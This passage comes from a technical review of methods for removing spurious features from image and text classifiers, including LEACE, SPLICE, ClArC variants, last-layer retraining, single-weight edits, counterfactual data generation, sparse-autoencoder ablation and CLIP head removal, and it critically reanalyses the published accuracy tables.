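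Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained each INLP probe on examples from a single class. Their results still got worse as the correlation grew. They classified tweets by sentiment and removed information about the writer's dialect, which was associated with race. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the negative ones were in the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, since dialect had become useful evidence of sentiment. But 67% is also well below the 76% that the unedited classifier reached when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, which suggests that the edit also removed information about sentiment.

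Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to prevent this loss with SPLICE. Like LEACE, it blocks every linear readout of the feature, but it also keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which uses the method's later name, SPLINCE, notes that this is stricter than preserving the covariance's size, because its direction can't change either. In biographies where gender matched the label "professor" 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with that label. SPLICE kept all of it and led to higher average and worst-group accuracy after refitting the final layer.

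However, SPLICE does not recover information that LEACE has destroyed. Holstege and colleagues prove that refitting the final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives the same predictions for all projections that remove the same directions. SPLICE mainly strengthens the remaining signal, which helps if the final layer is unchanged or if a penalty keeps its weights small. In the water example, SPLICE would multiply the final score by almost 15, but every label would be the same as with LEACE.

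With the later weights frozen, the results were mixed. One experiment measured how strongly a language model's choice between "he" and "she" depended on stereotypes about a profession and on factual gender, as in "waitress". LEACE and SPLICE both almost removed the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. LEACE lowered this factor to 12.1, while SPLICE moved it further from the original, to 24.3. In Llama 3 8B, the original factor was 19.0, and SPLICE stayed closer to it (13.4) than LEACE did (7.7). On the full set of 28 professions, where the correlation with gender was probably weaker, both methods gave 81.1% accuracy without refitting.

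Balancing the data before fitting the projection seems the more direct remedy for an image classifier, if the editor has enough conflicting pictures or can make matched pairs. But it can't help if the network's own direction for the feature overlaps with a class.

### Overlap in trained networks

Bareeva and colleagues measured such overlaps in the networks trained on ten kinds of bird and ten background objects. For EfficientNet-B0, the cosines between each object's direction and each class's average direction range from −0.80 to 0.90, and 36 of the 100 are above 0.5 in absolute value. They used matched pairs to find the directions, so an imbalance between classes in the examples can't explain the overlaps. The training data doesn't simply explain them either, because the objects appeared only beside the first class, while the largest overlap was with the third. P-ClArC reduced EfficientNet-B0's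 accuracy on clean pictures from 86.6% to 10.7%, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give.

In ResNet18, the direction for the green box overlapped with the direction for the class that the box made the network predict. Clean images of birds in that class lay far along the box direction, so removing that direction moved them towards the other class. For skin lesions, the directions for plasters, ink and reflections were also not at right angles to those for the diagnoses.

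### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose R-ClArC, which applies the same projection only when a condition holds. The network first processes the picture normally, and a rule then selects the artifacts to remove. If it selects none, the original prediction stands. Otherwise the second part of the network runs again on the projected activations.

They tested two conditions and their combination. The first is that the network predicts a label associated with the artifact, for example "horse" for hurdles. Under this condition, the edit doesn't affect zebras that the network classifies as zebras. The second is that a detector, here a linear probe on the same layer, finds the artifact. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two-class bird pictures. In the training data, the green box appeared on birds of the first class that were mislabelled as the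 second.

| Network and pictures | Unedited | Always | If class predicted | If detected | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| ResNet18, with box | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG16, clean | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| VGG16, with box | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
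| EfficientNet-B0, with box | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

For ResNet18, the detector preserves nearly all the clean accuracy and nearly all the gain on pictures with the box. But the 100% under constant projection could come from giving every picture the same label. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and the published scores imply that 33 pictures had the box, all of them showing birds of the first class. A network that gave every picture the first label would be right on all 33 and on 67 of the 167 clean ones, or 40.1%. The ResNet18 edited by constant projection therefore appears to have stopped distinguishing the two classes.

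The detector sends pictures with the box to this edit. It apparently caught 32 of the 33, and the edit gave them the first label, which happened to be right. The test included no birds of the second class with a box, and the corrected network would probably have mislabelled them. The 97.0% therefore shows that the box no longer forces the wrong label, but not that the network can recognise a bird beside a box.

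No condition repaired either of the other two networks. In VGG16, constant projection seems to have given every picture the second label. The class condition then corrected nothing and left clean accuracy unchanged, because it applied the edit only to pictures that already had that label.

The skin lesion results cover clean test images, images with natural artifacts, and images onto which Bareeva and colleagues had pasted a reflection.

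| Network and pictures | Unedited | Always | If class predicted | If detected | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18, natural artifacts | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18, pasted reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16, natural artifacts | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
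| VGG16, pasted reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, natural artifacts | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, pasted reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Conditional correction clearly improves locality. Constant projection lowered the three networks' accuracy on clean pictures by 15.7 to 33.8 points, while the combined condition lowered it by at most 0.9. The evidence that conditional correction improves edit success is weaker. The percentages for natural artifacts are consistent with a set of only 56 pictures, in which case ResNet18's gain from 80.4% to 82.1% would be one picture. On pasted reflections, using the detector alone made ResNet18 slightly worse, and constant projection worked better for VGG16 than every conditional version.

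### Missed pictures and edited pictures

A detector's misses limit edit success directly. If it catches a share h of the pictures that contain the feature, accuracy on those pictures is:

accuracy = h × (edited network's accuracy on caught pictures) + (1 − h) × (unedited network's accuracy on missed pictures)

On pictures with pasted reflections, VGG16 scored 20.1% unedited, 56.8% with constant projection, and 27.6% with the detector. The score with the detector is what we would expect if it had caught about a fifth of the reflections. This estimate is rough because constant projection also removed the directions for plasters and ink, and the pictures the detector caught may not be typical.

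The same detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out pictures, but these could include up to five pictures without a reflection for each one with it. At that ratio, a detector that never reported a reflection would be 83% accurate, and one that was 93.4% accurate could still miss about 40% of the reflections. Pasted reflections may also look different from the natural ones used to train the detector. An editor should therefore measure the share of pictures with the feature that the detector catches, preferably on conflicting pictures.

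The class condition did better than the detector on pasted reflections in all three networks, probably because a spurious feature usually does harm by pushing the prediction towards its associated label, which is when this condition applies. But it also edits clean pictures with that label, and EfficientNet-B0 lost 6.7 points on clean lesions as a result. The class condition was also no better than constant projection for ResNet18 on the two-class birds.

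Neither condition improves the projection. In the constructed example with an overlap of 0.9, an edit that did not affect clean pictures would still leave accuracy at 80.8% on pictures with the artifact. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on lesions with natural artifacts likewise fell from 83.9% to about 60%, with or without a condition. On the ten-class birds, its accuracy on pictures with background objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5% with the detector, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. The unedited network may have relied on the objects for some of its correct answers, but a network that had only stopped using them should still do at least as well as guessing.

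Conditional correction also helps little with a feature that is always present, since a detector for both Waterbirds backgrounds would trigger on every picture. It is better suited to occasional features such as plasters and ink. Bareeva and colleagues suggest combining the conditions with LEACE or INLP instead of P-ClArC, which might reduce the damage to the pictures that are edited, but they did not test this.

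## Refitting the final layer or retraining on corrected examples

Projection changes the activations but not the final layer. Refitting the final layer keeps the activations and changes how much each one counts towards a label. A more drastic option is to retrain the whole network on pictures altered so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

### Deep feature reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the normal test pictures. Another network, which had seen no birds on mismatched backgrounds in training, scored 38.4% in its worst group on the normal pictures but 94% on the grey backgrounds. A network trained only on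 birds against grey scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%. The fault therefore seemed to lie mostly in how the final layer weighed the background against the bird.

Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), discards the final layer and fits a new one to pictures in which all groups are equally common. They kept every validation picture from the smallest group and drew the same number from each of the others. For two labels, coded as y = 1 and y = −1, the new weights w and constant b minimise:

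average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·a + b))) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The average runs over the balanced pictures, and a is the last list of activations. The λ term penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the final layer ten times, each time to a different random draw, and averaged the weights.

In balanced data, water gives no information about the label, so using it doesn't improve the fit. In the earlier two-activation example, where one activation carried the background and the other the bird, the refitted layer would give the background a weight near zero and classify about 97.7% of both aligned and conflicting pictures correctly.

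*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes most of the method's benefit to better balance between groups, based on its experiments. It also considers whether held-out pictures might work better for a refit because ordinary training tends to squeeze the activations of each class together only for the training pictures. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report results without balanced groups in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. On Waterbirds, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% when conflicting pictures were available. Without them, it reached only 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network trained on the same data.

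### What a refit protects and what it changes

DFR leaves every activation unchanged, so it cannot damage the network's internal representation of birds. But it replaces all the weights of the final layer, and the formula doesn't refer to the old predictions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, measured the effect on each group. In their skin-lesion data, from ISIC, coloured patches appeared beside nearly half the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so they pasted patches onto malignant lesions to create the missing group. The table gives percentage accuracy.

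| Group | Unedited | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

On Waterbirds, accuracy rose by 4.8 and 19.7 points in the conflicting groups and fell by 4.0 and 1.5 points in the aligned groups, so the gains outweighed the losses. The skin lesions are a better test of locality because half of them have no patch, and predictions on these changed a great deal. Among lesions without a patch, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on benign ones and rose by 21.5 points on malignant ones. Because most test lesions are benign, overall accuracy on images without a patch fell from roughly 88% to 80%.

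Much of this change probably comes from the refit's class balance rather than from patches. The original training data contained about 7.5 benign lesions for every malignant one, while the refit used equal numbers, which makes the new layer more likely to predict "malignant". Adding log(1/7.5), or about −2, to the malignant score would roughly undo this shift. A clinic might prefer to keep the shift because it means fewer missed cancers, but that decision is separate from correcting for patches.

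The patch results are also doubtful evidence of edit success. The unedited network was no worse on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one, so the pasted patches apparently did not mislead it. After the refit, malignant and benign lesions were both easier to classify with a patch than without. This could happen if the new layer had learned to tell pasted patches, which were always beside malignant lesions, from natural ones, which were always beside benign lesions. The refit would then have introduced a new spurious association. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well would show whether it did.

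Le and colleagues also looked at individual activations. Some responded only to the lesion, and some only to patches or other irrelevant areas. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin data and 65% on Waterbirds, which removed many of the irrelevant activations. But it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and a refit can't separate those two responses. The limit from the earlier illustration also applies here. With an overlap of 0.6 between artifact and class, no final layer that ignores the artifact could exceed 94.5% on clean pictures.

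For a classifier with many labels, the choice of refit data matters even more. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture and more on shape. They measured *shape bias*, the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that the network classifies by shape. Refitting the final layer on pictures with altered textures raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When they mixed ordinary pictures into the refit data, shape bias rose to 30.6%, about three-quarters of the earlier gain, and accuracy fell only to 74.5%.

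### Changing one weight

Hakemi and colleagues change a single weight in the original final layer. They treat the spurious feature as a hidden subclass. For instance, a hair-colour classifier that associates men with dark hair has a hidden subclass "male" within its dark-haired class. A method that can make a network forget a class should also be able to make it forget a hidden subclass.

The first step is to find the weight. Hakemi and colleagues copy the network, give the copy a new final layer that predicts the spurious feature, and train only that layer. They then score each of its weights e for the hidden class c:

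score = (H(G) / H(A)) × G_c × A_c

A_c is the total activation passing through the weight for pictures of class c, and G_c is the total sensitivity of the loss to that weight for the same pictures. H is entropy, which is high when a total is spread evenly over the classes and low when a few classes account for most of it. Dividing by H(A) favours activations that respond to few classes, which should help locality. Multiplying by H(G) favours weights that matter to many classes, and the reasoning is that these weights do more to tell classes apart. In a test on handwritten digits, the full score removed subclasses more completely than G_c × A_c alone and did slightly less damage to the rest, even though multiplying by H(G) seems to work against locality.

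The second step changes the corresponding weight w_j in the original network:

full value = −(|w|² − w_j² + 1) / w_j

new weight = r × full value + (1 − r) × w_j

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights for the label, and r, between 0 and 1, is the edit strength. The full value makes the plane that relates the score to the activations perpendicular to its old position. The weight can still affect the score, although Hakemi and colleagues describe the change as cancelling the weight's ability to discriminate. For example, if a label has only one weight, equal to 2, the full value is −0.5, so a higher activation now lowers the label's score.

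Setting the new weight to zero and solving for r gives the strength at which the activation stops counting at all:

r₀ = w_j² / (|w|² + 1)

Suppose w_j is 0.1 and the other squared weights sum to 1. The full value is then −20, and r₀ is about 0.005. At r = 0.13, the new weight is about −2.5, or 25 times its old size with the opposite sign. This helps explain how changing one weight can correct for a feature spread over many activations. The new weight offsets the feature's other routes to the label without removing them. The change could also cause damage, because anything else that raises this activation now counts heavily against the label.

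### Results of the single-weight edit

Hakemi and colleagues report worst-group accuracy and the gap between it and average accuracy, so the average is the sum of the two. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. In MetaShift, the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the training dogs with benches and bikes, while the test animals appear with shelves. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy, the gap and the calculated average, in that order.

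| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3 / 24.4 / 99.7 | 48.8 / 47.1 / 95.9 | 62.1 / 10.8 / 72.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 2.1 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 4.0 / 92.9 | 66.0 / 7.6 / 73.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 / 1.3 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 3.0 / 91.3 | 72.8 / 4.7 / 77.5 |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2 / 1.9 / 95.1 | 84.9 / 5.4 / 90.3 | 78.3 / 0.1 / 78.4 |

On Waterbirds, the edit raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.6. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 36.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 5.6. The gap column alone does not show these drops in average accuracy.

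The drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds is probably overstated. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so even an average weighted by training shares could reach 99.7% only if the network classified every picture in the other three groups correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues, who use those weights, report an average of 98.1% for ordinary training. Measured from 98.1%, the drop would be about three points.

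Comparisons between the rows also need care because the figures come from papers that used different networks and tuning. The Waterbirds and CelebA results for Group DRO and DFR match those that Kirichenko and colleagues list. At least one copied result seems to be wrong. For the method Just Train Twice, Hakemi and colleagues give a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA, but Kirichenko and colleagues give 81.1% and list 88.0% as the average. The single-weight edit leads DFR by 0.3 points on Waterbirds, which is about the size of the reported variation between runs. On CelebA, it trails DFR by 3.4 points and also has a lower average.

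MetaShift is the most encouraging case, since both figures rose. Accuracy improved for both cats and dogs, the only groups in the test, up to a strength of about 0.01. Moving the threshold between them could have closed the gap without reducing the reliance on furniture, but that alone could not have raised accuracy for both animals.

Hakemi and colleagues also edited vision transformers, which relied much less on the spurious features before editing. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.1% to 95.4% on CelebA. These corrections were smaller, and average accuracy also fell less, by 0.6 and 0.3 points respectively.

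### Over-correction and the digit 3

At larger strengths, the edit starts to harm another group. In MetaShift, dogs were the worst group before the edit. As the strength r increased, cats became the worst group instead, and still larger values ruined the classifier. Hakemi and colleagues give the best strengths as 13 for Waterbirds, 65 for CelebA and 0.0199 for MetaShift, though the first two are presumably percentages, since r cannot exceed 1. Hakemi and colleagues suggest that CelebA needed a larger strength because its features are more entangled, which they infer from two-dimensional maps of the activations.

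In an experiment with handwritten digits, the network only had to classify each digit as even or odd, so each digit was a hidden subclass of one of those two classes. The edit removed nine of the ten digits with little loss on the others, but it could not fully remove the 3 at any strength. Hakemi and colleagues suspect that this is because every feature of a 3 also occurs in an 8, in which case no weight would belong to the 3 alone.

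Their tests on complete classes are weaker evidence of locality than this, although the results look cleaner. In a network with 100 classes, accuracy on the remaining classes improved as they removed up to 98 of the others. But each removal also eliminated a possible wrong answer, and after 98 removals each picture had only one plausible wrong label left.

### Are group labels really unnecessary?

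Hakemi and colleagues list their method as needing no group labels for training or validation. They explain that the editor only has to know what the spurious feature is and have some data, which can come from another source, for training the copied network to recognise it. For Waterbirds, they used landscape photographs labelled as water or land and the bird outlines supplied with the dataset.

For CelebA, however, they used gender labels for 202,599 photographs, more than the whole training set. These photographs already have hair-colour labels, and the two labels together define each photograph's group, so someone with that data could run DFR or group DRO.

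Choosing the strength is a more general problem. Hakemi and colleagues search for the largest r that neither lowers average accuracy too much nor makes another group the least accurate. This requires knowing each group's accuracy, which appears to require group labels on some held-out pictures. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* is more explicit, saying that its version of last-layer retraining needs no group labels "other than for model selection". Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in the field use such labels for tuning, and argue that anyone who has them should also use them to fit the model.

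That argument is weaker when labels are very scarce, because choosing one number takes less data than fitting a whole layer. The single-weight edit doesn't need group labels for the original training pictures, but it has not been shown to work without any group labels at all.

Some methods guess which pictures conflict. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Shikai Qiu and co-workers refit the final layer with more weight on examples that the original network predicts poorly, since many of these will be conflicting. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, which used no group information to select the final model, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 74.9% to 78.6%, and average accuracy fell from 93.6% to 88.5%.

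### Retraining on counterfactual pictures

If conflicting pictures are missing, an editor can try to make them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, let the classifier's own mistakes determine which pictures to make. A *counterfactual* here is a copy of a picture, changed just enough for the classifier to give a different label. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, repeats these steps:

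1. For each picture, an image generator produces a counterfactual for another label.
2. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, judges whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual joins the training data under the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

Suppose the picture shows a blond woman and the target label is "not blond". If the generator darkens her hair, the classifier was responding to hair. If it removes her make-up and leaves her hair blond, the classifier was responding to make-up, and the new picture is an example of a blond person without make-up. Nobody has to know in advance that make-up is the problem. Bender and colleagues choose between rounds by the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, because ordinary validation pictures may contain the same spurious association.

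The experiments covered five tasks, each with a misleading feature (in brackets): judging the brightness of a square (background brightness), recognising smiles (a copyright tag), recognising blond hair (gender), finding tumours in tissue samples (the hospital), and classifying ovarian follicles (their size). Each of the first four had 1,000 training pictures and a strong spurious association. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, with equal weight for each group. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the artifact's direction.

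| Task | Unedited | Counterfactual distillation | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Tumour | 55.3 | 78.7 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Follicle | 65.9 | 83.9 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

DFR barely helped on the first two tasks, perhaps because 1,000 pictures contain very few conflicting ones. Counterfactual distillation did much better on those tasks and also worked when the training data contained no conflicting pictures.

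Bender and colleagues say the comparison put their method at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But in most of their experiments the teacher was another network, trained on additional data without the artificial association. That is a considerable advantage, and an editor who had such a network could use it as the classifier. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the square task, with a weaker association, and their method also worked well there. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing.

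The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. On the tumour task, replacing the generator with one of three older ones left accuracy at 55.3% or lowered it to between 48% and 51%. The averages also don't show how much accuracy differs between groups. The 94.5% average on the square task means that accuracy is at least 78% in every group, but with an average of 79.1%, as on the blond task, accuracy in the worst group could be as low as 16.4%.

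### Editing the picture or swapping its background

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) give written instructions to an image-editing model instead of using counterfactuals. A program first lists keywords for each picture and selects the one most informative about the label, such as "water" for waterbirds. The editing model then changes either the background or the bird so that the two conflict. Seo and colleagues add both kinds of edited picture to the original data and train a classifier from scratch.

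With all conflicting pictures removed from the Waterbirds training data, ordinary training gave 21.7% accuracy on conflicting test pictures and 95.1% on aligned ones. Training with the edited pictures gave 58.3% and 91.5%. Stopping that training at the point with the best conflicting accuracy raised the first figure to 69.0% but lowered the second to 83.1%. The stopping point depended on the test data, so the 69.0% is optimistic.

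Editing existing pictures worked better than generating new ones from captions. The average of the two accuracies was 74.9% with edited pictures and 62.0% with generated ones. Seo and colleagues suggest that captions miss details such as pose and camera angle, which editing preserves.

Roder and Schweighofer's method needs no written instructions, but it only applies to backgrounds. They roughly marked the birds in 287 pictures and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. Their program cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background and pastes the bird onto a randomly chosen background. When the original data contained no conflicting pictures, worst-group accuracy reached 92.2% and overall accuracy was 95.1%.

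Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for this method because Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The gains were less consistent on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3% in one of its hardest settings but did not improve in the easiest. Swapping backgrounds also would not remove a plaster that overlaps a lesion.

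### Data, cost and risk to other behaviour

DFR needs the least computation of these methods for someone who already has a balanced set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a final layer on 1.2 million pictures in minutes on a single graphics processor, once they had computed the activations. The single-weight edit also trains only a final layer, about 4,000 weights, but requires a search for the right strength. Methods that make new pictures take far more computation. Seo and colleagues needed up to 50 GB of graphics memory to make two edited copies of each training picture, and counterfactual distillation has to generate pictures and retrain the classifier in every round.

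Retraining takes more computation, but it can change the activations themselves. If the network has merged lesion and patch into one activation, retraining can in principle separate them, whereas DFR and the single-weight edit have to use the merged one. But retraining can also change any other behaviour of the network. The usual way to limit this is to keep the original pictures in the training data, as Seo and colleagues do, partly to avoid new biases. This preserves accuracy on familiar kinds of picture, but does not require the new network to classify any particular picture as the old one did.

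A final-layer edit can also limit the damage because each weight affects the score of only one label, as in the earlier example of horses and zebras. DFR loses this advantage because it refits all the labels at once. Editing a single weight preserves it, but horses that raise the edited activation for some other reason may lose their label. Worst-group accuracy on two-label datasets is a poor measure of either risk, so anyone editing a larger classifier should also compare the old and new predictions for each label on clean pictures.

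## Switching off individual internal features

If one activation responds to both a lesion and a patch, refitting the final layer cannot separate the two. Another approach splits the network's internal activity into different units, in the hope that some carry only the spurious feature. The editor then switches off only those units. In the bird classifier, these might be one unit for lakes and another for bamboo.

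Single activations, often called *neurons*, make poor units because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried three alternatives:

- *Attention heads* are the parallel parts of an attention layer in a transformer. Each head gathers information from across the picture and adds its own contribution to the activations.
- *Singular vectors* come from splitting one head's weights into separate channels. Each channel responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes along one direction in the outgoing ones.
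- *Sparse autoencoder features* are directions that a separate network learns from the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary is larger than the layer to allow for superposition. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as the layer had activations. For activations a, the result is:

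a = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + e

Here b is a constant list of numbers, each v is a direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current input. The remainder e is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training reduces the size of e while penalising large values of f, which leaves most features at zero for any given input. Training needs no labels, but someone must then work out what each direction represents, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

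Disabling (or *ablating*) feature i sets its strength to zero:

a′ = a − fᵢvᵢ

Switching off a feature resembles the projections described earlier, but it measures the feature differently. In the sticking-plaster illustration, the class direction u and the plaster direction v had a cosine of 0.6, and a positive picture with a plaster lay at 2u + 5v. Projection measures everything along v, which comes to 6.2, including 1.2 from the class signal. Subtracting 6.2v reduces the class signal from 2 to 1.28. A good autoencoder would give the plaster feature a strength of 5, and subtracting 5v would leave the class signal at 2. On a picture without a plaster, the edit would subtract nothing.

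This depends on the autoencoder measuring the feature correctly. If it measured the plaster's strength as 4 instead of 5, a fifth of the plaster's influence would remain. If the feature also responded to some lesions, the edit would remove some of the classifier's information about them.

### SHIFT: a person chooses the features

Marks and colleagues built a correction method called SHIFT on these features. They tested it on a text classifier, but the steps would be the same for images:

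1. Rank the features by their effect on the classifier's output and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Ablate the marked features.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

For the ranking, let m be −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. A feature's effect is:

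effect = m with the feature set to zero − m with the feature unchanged

A large positive effect means the classifier relies on the feature to reach the training label. Calculating every effect exactly would take a separate run per feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effects from how sensitive m is to each feature, measured at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

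The test used short professional biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. This is harder than Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures go against the spurious association. The classifier was a linear readout from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The ranking left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies. They interpreted the features using general text, without any more labelled biographies.

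The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the percentage of predictions that match the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Male professors and female nurses are the aligned groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
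|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 neurons chosen using labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 features chosen using labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

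Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier whose only inputs are a text's similarities to each concept in a list. The two rows "chosen using labels" show the results of ablating the units that contribute most to predicting gender in the balanced data, which an editor would not normally have.

SHIFT raised accuracy on the conflicting groups by 60 points and lowered it on the aligned groups by 6.8 points. The classifier trained on balanced data did no better on the aligned groups, so a loss of about this size is expected once gender stops helping. Further training then improved accuracy on both sets of groups, even though it used the same biographies, where gender predicts the label perfectly. Most of the gender information was no longer available to the classifier, so it apparently had to learn from the rest. By contrast, in the earlier test on biographies, refitting a classifier after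 LEACE brought back much of the gender gap.

The reported worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for the 55 features chosen using labels looks wrong. If these features gave 84.2% accuracy across the two conflicting groups, and those groups were equal in size, neither group could be below 68.4%. Accuracy on the aligned groups was higher still. SHIFT's apparent 13-point lead over this row should therefore carry little weight.

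Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as working without advance knowledge of the spurious signal, but the person using it still has to recognise the signal when it turns up. That was easy here because the researchers had chosen gender themselves, and gender is clearly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. It would be harder to decide whether a feature for hospitals is irrelevant in a classifier of nurses, or a feature for the sea in a classifier of gulls. The test also covers only one dataset, two professions and a small model. None of the scores come from biographies without signs of gender, so they are not evidence of locality in the strict sense.

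### Removing whole heads from CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied the same idea to Waterbirds with much larger units, attention heads. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. It classifies a bird by picking the label whose description, such as "An image of a waterbird", has the list closest to the picture's. The picture's list is a sum of contributions from all the layers, and the last four attention layers contribute most of what matters for classification. In the medium-sized network they studied, ViT-L/14, these four layers contain 64 heads.

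Each head's contribution is in the same space as the text, so descriptions can label it. The program starts with 3,498 descriptions and picks the one along which the head's output varies most from picture to picture. It then removes that direction and repeats the search. One head's top descriptions were all shapes, such as "A semicircular arch" and "An oval". Another's were places, including city parks, subway stations and boating on a lake.

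Gandelsman and colleagues read these descriptions, marked the heads that responded to locations, and replaced each head's direct contribution to the final list with its average over many pictures. Later layers still received the head's output, and the method required no training. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of network. For comparison, they also ran five trials, each removing ten randomly chosen heads, and reported the best result.

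| Network | Unedited | Best random removal | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (small) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L/14 (medium) | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H/14 (large) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

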